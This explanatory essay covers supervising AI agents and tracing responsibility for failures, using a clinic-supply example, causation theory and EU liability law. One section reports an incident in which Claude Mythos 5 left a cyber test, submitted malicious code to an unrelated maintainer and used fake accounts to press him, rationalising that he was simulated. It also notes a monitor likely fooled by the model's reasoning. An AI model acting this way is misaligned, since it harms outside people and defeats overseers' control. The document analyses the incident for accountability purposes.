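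OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, says that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". OpenAI's document also says models should be truthful about what they know and do. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the update adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

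These are close to the conditions that make delegation work, but the document describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave rather than how they do behave. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI says current models don't yet fully meet the new version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the document's new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about hard cases. In the document, OpenAI also asks models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, which is sensible but gives little guidance about an order whose main consequences nobody can foresee.

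### A working procedure

Since neither full control nor full delegation suits every action, the managers can match the supervision to the action:

1. Sort actions by how easily people could undo them and how well anyone can predict their effects.
2. Approve uncertain actions in stages, starting small.
3. Before each stage, write down which observations will stop the work and what will happen then.
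4. Cap the size of any one action, and the total over a period.
5. Record the forecasts behind each approval, and score the overseer as well as the agent.

| Action by the clinics' agent | Can people undo it? | Are the effects predictable? | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder gloves from the usual supplier | Yes, by ordering less next time | Yes | Agent acts alone within a monthly budget; a manager checks a random sample |
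| Move antibiotic orders towards the cheapest supplier | Only partly, once the rival cuts its stock | No | Stages of 55% and then 60% of orders, each lasting at least six weeks, with stopping rules |
| Destroy a batch that its maker has recalled | No | Yes | A pharmacist confirms the batch number first |
| Sign a two-year exclusive contract | No | No | Managers decide; the agent may only set out the options |

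To judge whether they could undo an action, the managers should ask whether they could get back to last month's position, not just whether they could cancel the order. They can switch suppliers in a day, but they can't refill the rival's warehouse that quickly. The effect chain they drew up before acting shows which links depend on someone's choice, and therefore which effects are hardest to predict.

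Each stage has to last long enough for people to react. In the example, the supplier took six weeks to raise its price, so a two-week trial would have looked like a success. A small stage can also mislead, because a supplier with 55 per cent of the orders may hold its price and raise it only when it has 90 per cent and the clinics have no other supplier to turn to. A successful stage is therefore good evidence that the next will succeed only if the next stage is not much larger.

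Stopping rules work best if the managers write them before they have a reason to defend the plan. For the antibiotic, they might stop if the supplier's quote rises by more than 5 per cent or if the rival's stock falls below four weeks' demand. Stopping should mean returning to an even split, since halting all orders would cause shortages. The managers should get the figures directly from the suppliers, because an agent that controls the only source of bad news could hide it, like the agent that could block the camera.

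A rule that raises alarms too easily will also stop sound plans. If it has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each week, it has a 74 per cent chance of stopping a sound plan at least once in 26 weeks. Reducing the weekly chance to 1 per cent lowers this to 23 per cent, but the rule then needs stronger evidence and will usually take longer to detect a real problem.

Caps protect the clinics against effects that no rule mentions. They need to cover totals because an agent can split one large order into many small ones. Capping each supplier's share of orders at 60 per cent would probably have left the rival with more stock when the outbreak came, although nobody had predicted one. If the cheapest supplier charges 10 per cent less, raising its share from half the orders to 95 per cent would save about 4.7 per cent of the antibiotic bill, while stopping at 60 per cent would save only about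 1 per cent. The managers give up the remaining savings of about 3.7 per cent to keep a second supplier.

Scoring an overseer's forecasts shows whether their approvals can be trusted. Suppose a manager approves 20 actions, each time giving a 90 per cent chance that the supplier will hold its price, and it does so 14 times. The manager's Brier score is 0.25, where lower is better. An agent that said 70 per cent each time would score 0.21. That would be a reason to take the agent's forecasts more seriously and to make the manager explain any approval that depends on a supplier's goodwill.

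But the scores cover only the actions the manager allowed. A manager who refuses too many actions never sees the good results those actions would have had, and so never learns that they were too cautious. Managers can correct for this by randomly choosing a few refused actions that are small and easy to undo, letting them go ahead, and comparing the results with the forecasts that led to the refusals.

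## Tracing a failure and assigning responsibility

Caps, stopping rules and approvals make failures rarer, but some will still happen, and somebody then has to find out why. It is better to leave the question of blame until the end of the investigation, because investigators who already have a culprit in mind tend to stop looking once they have evidence against that person.

### The order of an investigation

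1. Preserve the records and the state of the system.
2. Fix the timeline.
3. List the rival explanations, including some that don't involve the agent.
4. Test each one, by replay where possible.
5. Only then decide who is responsible.

When three of the 40 clinics ran out of medicine in week 15, the managers should have copied the agent's notes, software, settings and messages that day. Long-running agents replace their older history with summaries, so evidence can disappear while people are still deciding whether to investigate. The managers should also have asked both suppliers to keep their records, since the agent's trajectory doesn't contain the rival's reasons for cutting its stock.

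Complete records let investigators correct their own mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got into real outside systems during tests. The search found three cases, but it had left out some transcripts of tests that also had internet access. When Anthropic noticed this in August, it found a fourth case, from January. It could not have found that case if it had deleted its test records after six months. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found no other cases as serious as the first four.

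A timeline should show both when each event happened and when the agent could first have known about it. Suppose the supplier raised its price on a Monday but the agent didn't read the new quote until Thursday. An order the agent placed on Wednesday can't have been a response to the price rise, although it may look like a foolish one.

Each rival explanation should come with a change that would have prevented the shortage if the explanation is right.

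| Explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The model chose badly | Let a different model continue from the same point |
| The harness dropped a supplier's warning from the agent's notes | Put the warning back and run the agent again |
| The managers' instructions stressed cost too heavily | Change the instructions |
| The outbreak would have emptied every warehouse anyway | Compare the outbreak's demand with what the suppliers could have held |

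A replay can test the first three, provided the restored run matches the original. The managers may also find that several changes would each have prevented the shortage. This is normal and means the shortage had several causes.

### When either agent was enough

Lawyers and investigators usually begin with the but-for test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the action. The test works well except when there are two causes and either would have produced the harm on its own.

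Suppose the clinics use one agent to forecast demand and another to schedule vans. At 9:00 one morning, each agent starts a large job on the ordering server, which runs out of memory and crashes. Either job alone would have crashed the server, so removing just one would not have prevented the outage. By the but-for test, neither agent caused the outage, which can't be right, because their jobs used up the memory.

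Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) repairs the test by letting an investigator change other facts first. Slightly simplified, an action is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The action and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some setting of the other facts under which the outcome depends on the action. Under that setting, the action as it really was must still produce the outcome, even after the investigator returns any of the remaining facts to their actual values.
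3. The description of the cause contains nothing unnecessary.

To test whether the forecaster caused the outage, the investigator supposes that the scheduler never started its job. The outage then depends on the forecaster, whose job is enough to crash the server, so the forecaster's action is a cause. The same reasoning makes the scheduler's action a cause. A third agent was ordering gloves at 9:00, but its action is not a cause. Its order used almost no memory, so the outage doesn't depend on it, whichever other jobs the investigator supposes never started.

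The second half of condition 2 matters when one action produces the outcome before another can. Suppose the forecaster crashes the server at 9:00, and the scheduler sends its job at 9:05, after the server is down. The forecaster's action still fails the but-for test, since the scheduler would have crashed the server five minutes later. But if the investigator holds fixed the fact that the scheduler's job never ran, there is no outage without the forecaster, so the forecaster's action is a cause. The scheduler's action is not a cause. It makes a difference only if the investigator supposes that the forecaster did nothing, and even then, sending the job produces no outage once the investigator restores the fact that the job never ran.

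The answer therefore depends on whether an investigator can tell from the records that the second job never ran. If the log recorded only each job's date, the investigator would have to treat the two agents alike. The answer also depends on which facts the investigator includes in the model, and the definition does not specify which to include.

Halpern later proposed a stricter version, in which the investigator may hold other facts at their actual values but may not invent new ones. Under this version, when both jobs start at 9:00, the pair of jobs is the cause and each job is only part of it. Both versions describe the same events on the server, so investigators gain little by arguing over whether the forecaster was "a cause" or "part of a cause."

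### Degrees of responsibility and equal shares

Being a cause is a yes-or-no matter, and people often want to say that someone was more or less responsible. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern grade it as

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action. If a candidate wins a vote by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote was already decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter's responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the outage, one fact would have to change (the other agent's job), so each agent's responsibility is 1/2.

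The Shapley value gives the same number by averaging over the two orders in which the agents could join. If the forecaster joins first, it crashes the server and gets 1, and the scheduler gets 0 because the server has already crashed. The scores swap in the other order, so each agent averages 1/2.

That half doesn't mean there is a 50 per cent chance that the forecaster caused the outage, because nobody doubts what happened. Removing the forecaster would have changed nothing, so the half doesn't measure how much smaller the outage would have been without it, and a difference reward would give both agents zero. The half also doesn't mean that each agent's owner should pay half the damage, since one owner may have ignored a written warning about memory while the other had no way of knowing.

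The half also hides the difference between two opposite situations:

| How the server crashed | Would stopping the forecaster have prevented it? | Forecaster's degree of responsibility | Forecaster's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either job was enough | No | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| It took both jobs together | Yes | 1 | 1/2 |
| The forecaster's job did it alone | Yes | 1 | 1 |

An engineer trying to prevent the next crash needs the second column. In the first row, fixing one agent achieves nothing.

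Shapley shares also depend on how people count agents. If a developer splits the scheduler into two agents, each of which sends a job big enough to crash the server, the forecaster's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the forecaster does nothing differently. A company could therefore shrink its agent's share of an accident by arguing that its rivals' system was really several agents.

Neither number depends on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages an agent's responsibility over the situations it thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Taken literally, this measure would let an agent lower its blame by not finding things out.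 An investigator can avoid this by using the beliefs that a careful agent would have held, but what counts as careful is then open to argument.

### Effects that pass through other agents

In the outage both agents acted at once. More often one agent acts, others respond, and the harm comes partly through their responses. For such cases, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Stelios Triantafyllou and co-authors, 2025) splits the total effect of one action in a past run into a part that passes through agents' later actions and a part that passes through the environment. It then divides the first part among the agents by Shapley value and the second among the features of the environment.

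In the clinics' example, the concentrated order in week 4 led to 140 clinic-days of shortage instead of 110, a total effect of 30. Suppose after the order the forecaster saw plentiful stock and lowered its estimate of the reserve the clinics needed, and the scheduler cut the number of van trips. To find how much of the harm came through these two agents' responses, an investigator keeps the concentrated order but has both agents act as they would have after an even split. If shortages fall from 140 to 122, 18 of the 30 clinic-days came through the agents, and the other 12 came through prices and stocks.

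Suppose that changing only the scheduler's behaviour would have saved 10 of the 18, and changing only the forecaster's would have saved 4. Changing both would have saved all 18, which is more than 10 + 4, because the extra vans are more useful when there is a reserve to carry. The scheduler gets 10 if its behaviour is changed first and 14 if it is changed second, an average of 12. The forecaster gets 4 if changed first and 8 if changed second, an average of 6.

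This is more informative than a single share for each agent, because the managers learn that more than half the harm depended on how the other agents reacted. They can probably change those reactions more easily than they can change the suppliers. The breakdown doesn't show that the scheduler did anything wrong, since cutting van trips may have been sensible given the information it had.

The calculation needs a model good enough to work out what every agent would have done in the same run with the same random events. Triantafyllou and his co-authors tested the method on agents in a small grid world, some of them helped by a language model, and on a simulator of sepsis treatment. In both tests, the computer could calculate what would have happened. The clinics could restore their own agents but not their suppliers, so the figure of 12 would depend on guesses about how prices would have changed.

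### How often automated tools find the right step

Teams of agents produce logs too long for people to read after every failure, so developers have tried using language models to trace the failures. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. It contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step. The decisive step is the earliest one that would have turned the failure into a success if the agent had done it correctly.

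The researchers tried three ways of using a model: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported an error, and repeatedly asking it which half of the log contained the error. The best method identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. Showing the model the whole log worked best for finding the agent, and going step by step was better for finding the step.

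Later in 2025, *Abduct, Act, Predict* did better by making the model infer why a step went wrong, propose a correction and predict what would have followed. The model found the right step in 47.5 per cent of the logs from automatically built teams and 29.3 per cent of those from a team designed by hand. Today's models are much stronger than those in either paper, so current tools would probably score higher.

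A better model wouldn't fix the weakness in the answer key. The definition of a decisive step is counterfactual, but the annotators identified these steps by reading logs, without correcting them and rerunning the task. A perfect score would therefore show only that a model agrees with careful readers, who may be wrong about the cause. The sensible use of such a tool is to pick five or ten steps for an investigator to replay. Even if it identified the right agent 80 per cent of the time, it would be wrong in one case out of five, which is far too often to justify dismissing a supplier or retraining an agent.

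### How people misplace blame

People have trouble with the same task. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had volunteers command one side in a naval battle game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players received their final score at the end of the game. Thirty people took part, and the analysis covers 26 of them, each of whom played six games.

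Defence timing affected scores most, and sending defenders late and a few at a time worked best. Attack timing mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late without changing their defence, whereas after a good game they mostly kept their timing, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.002). Players also chose more cautious strategies after heavy losses than after large wins (*p* = 0.043), but there was no reliable difference between mild losses and wins (*p* = 0.135).

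Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decision. That is plausible, but the experiment was small, and they inferred the blame from how people played. They asked players after each game what had gone wrong but haven't yet analysed the answers. A player might have known that the defence was at fault but not how to improve it. The feedback was also less delayed than it sounds, because players could see a scoreboard throughout. If people go wrong in seven minutes with a scoreboard, they are unlikely to do better over 26 weeks without one.

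A second error is outcome bias, the tendency to judge the same decision more harshly when it happens to turn out badly. In experiments from 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described medical decisions and gambles to students and varied only the result. Students rated the thinking of a surgeon who went ahead with a risky operation more highly if the patient lived, even though the surgeon had the same information in both versions.

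When the investigator knows less than the person who decided, a bad result is some evidence about how good the decision was. Suppose half of an agent's orders are careless, and that careless orders lead to a shortage 30 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for careful ones. After a shortage, the chance that the order was careless rises from 50 to 60 per cent, so it would be a mistake to treat the shortage as proof of carelessness.

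The clinics' managers can guard against the bias by giving the week-4 records to a reviewer who doesn't know what happened in week 15. They should also include a few similar orders that turned out well, or the reviewer will guess that something went wrong. If the reviewer finds the concentrated order reasonable, the managers have learned that their supervision missed the risk too.

### The July 2026 test incident

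The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, investigated a failure of its own in the summer of 2026. It had given models a cybersecurity exercise that required them to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July. The activity had begun on 25 July, according to the technical report that Willison quotes.

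Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the institute went back through 122 runs and, in ten of them, found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the exercise, and made fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

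UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) rightly calls the incident serious and says it deserved a thorough investigation. The good result depended on the maintainer's judgement, not the model's, so dismissing the incident because it ended well would be outcome bias.

Some of the causes lay in the test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, a standard practice it has since ended, and the model ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet. Open access was a but-for cause, because without it the model could not have reached a real person. But the model took unsanctioned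 actions in only nine of its 43 runs in the exercise, so access alone didn't produce the conduct.

### What changing the facts showed

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. The obvious explanation is that the model mistakenly believed nobody real was involved and would have stopped if it had known otherwise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's full report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this explanation by changing what the model knew.

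The researchers started from the point in the run where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. Long runs at the institute periodically replace the model's history with a summary, so they made such a summary and added between 0 and 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI system inventing the replies to its commands so that nothing reached the outside world. They ran each version 25 times. In a parallel test, they stopped the model at the same point and asked it directly about the maintainer.

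| Rival explanation | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model had too little evidence that the target was real | 16 clarifications | It continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs |
| The model couldn't see that the attack would do harm | A direct question in place of the task | With about four clarifications, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope |
| Nobody had clearly forbidden the attack | The 16 clarifications and a section telling it not to attack | It continued in 3 of 25 runs |
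| Any model would have done the same from there | Other models in the same position | Claude Opus 5.5 never continued; several others often did |

The first row is strong evidence against the explanation that the model made an honest mistake. If better information would have stopped the model in even 11 per cent of runs, it would have continued in all 25 only about 5 per cent of the time. The second row strengthens this evidence, because the model could draw the right conclusion from the same summary when asked, but didn't act on it while working on the task.

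The third row shows the largest contrast in the experiment. An explicit prohibition reduced the attack rate from 100 per cent to 12 per cent (95 per cent interval roughly 3 to 31). The lack of a clear prohibition therefore strongly affected whether the model carried on, while the lack of information about the target had almost no effect. This result is not reassuring, because an agent that needs a specific order not to attack strangers will eventually be in a position to cause a harm that nobody thought to forbid.

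Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that he or she was simulated. One was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have. Another was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real person, so this person could not be real. If the errors were random, some would have supported the opposite conclusion. Lack of ability doesn't explain them either, because Mythos 5 gave more bad arguments than less capable models from the same company.

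The replay can't explain how the model came to reason like this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded completed tasks and so favoured convenient conclusions, a familiar risk of judging by outcomes, but they describe their evidence as indirect. Only the developer can test the idea, because doing so requires training two versions of the model with different rewards and comparing them.

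The replay has other limits. It began when the attack was already under way, so it shows what would have stopped the model from continuing, not what made it start. The researchers added the clarifications in bundles, so they didn't measure the effect of any single sentence, and they tested the prohibition only on top of all 16. They also replaced words such as "persona" and "sim" in the original summary with neutral ones, so even the version without clarifications differed slightly from the original. Telling a model that a person is real doesn't ensure that the model takes it as true. As the runs went on, Mythos 5 answered more often that the maintainer was simulated, regardless of what was in its summary. The experiment does rule out the explanation that the model merely lacked the information.

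In a wider test with 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. The last two probably made no attempts for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attempt attacks where they are easier.

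Newer Claude models also suspected far more often that their conduct was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. Training and suspicion both changed from one model to the next, so comparing the models can't separate their effects. A test that the newer models couldn't recognise would help, but it may not be possible to build one.

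Investigators should be careful with an agent's own account of its reasons. Its behavior under changed conditions is better evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and acknowledge having no clear way to verify it. They also cite Anthropic's finding that, in a separate incident, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct because the model's reasoning made the conduct look acceptable.

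The institute left internet access open and has accepted that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Anthropic trained a model that kept attacking after being told the target was real. Either could have prevented the incident, so by Chockler and Halpern's measure each has a responsibility of 1. The institute had a duty to contain its tests, and Anthropic had a duty to train a model that respects limits. One party's failure does not reduce the other's, and this analysis does not assign either a percentage of the blame.

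### When nobody can prove the cause

Courts have to decide a case even when the cause is uncertain. By default the injured person bears the loss, because they normally have to prove that the defendant caused it. A patient who missed treatment in week 15 would have little hope of proving how an AI agent's order affected a rival supplier's stock.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, moves some of that burden. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects without any need to show that they were careless. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but courts have to presume some of this in certain cases:

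- They presume a defect if the company doesn't disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- They presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect.
- They presume the defect, the link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they allege is likely.

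The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose the patient shows that the clinics' agent lacked a basic safeguard against relying on one supplier, and the court accepts this as a defect. Because such a defect would be expected to cause shortages, the court presumes that it caused this one. The agent's developer then has to show that the outbreak would have emptied the warehouses anyway. The evidence about the rival's stock is as thin as before, but this now weakens the developer's case instead of the patient's. Developers also have a good reason to preserve records, since a company that can't reconstruct what its agent did will struggle to rebut a presumption.

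The patient may find it hardest to prove that the product was defective. Many human buyers also choose the cheapest supplier, and if the court decides that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, a presumption about causation won't help. The directive also compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work, so the clinics couldn't use it to recover the extra money they spent on medicine. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

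When two companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from either. If the outage at 9:00 had injured a patient and both agents were defective, neither developer could avoid liability by blaming the other, and the patient would not have to divide the blame between them. The developers could argue afterwards about how to share the cost, and an equal split might be a reasonable starting point.

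As of 5 December 2026, the new rules don't yet apply. Member states have until 9 December to put them into national law, and the rules cover only products that reach the market after that date. A patient harmed by an agent already on sale would have to rely on the 1985 directive, which contains none of these presumptions.
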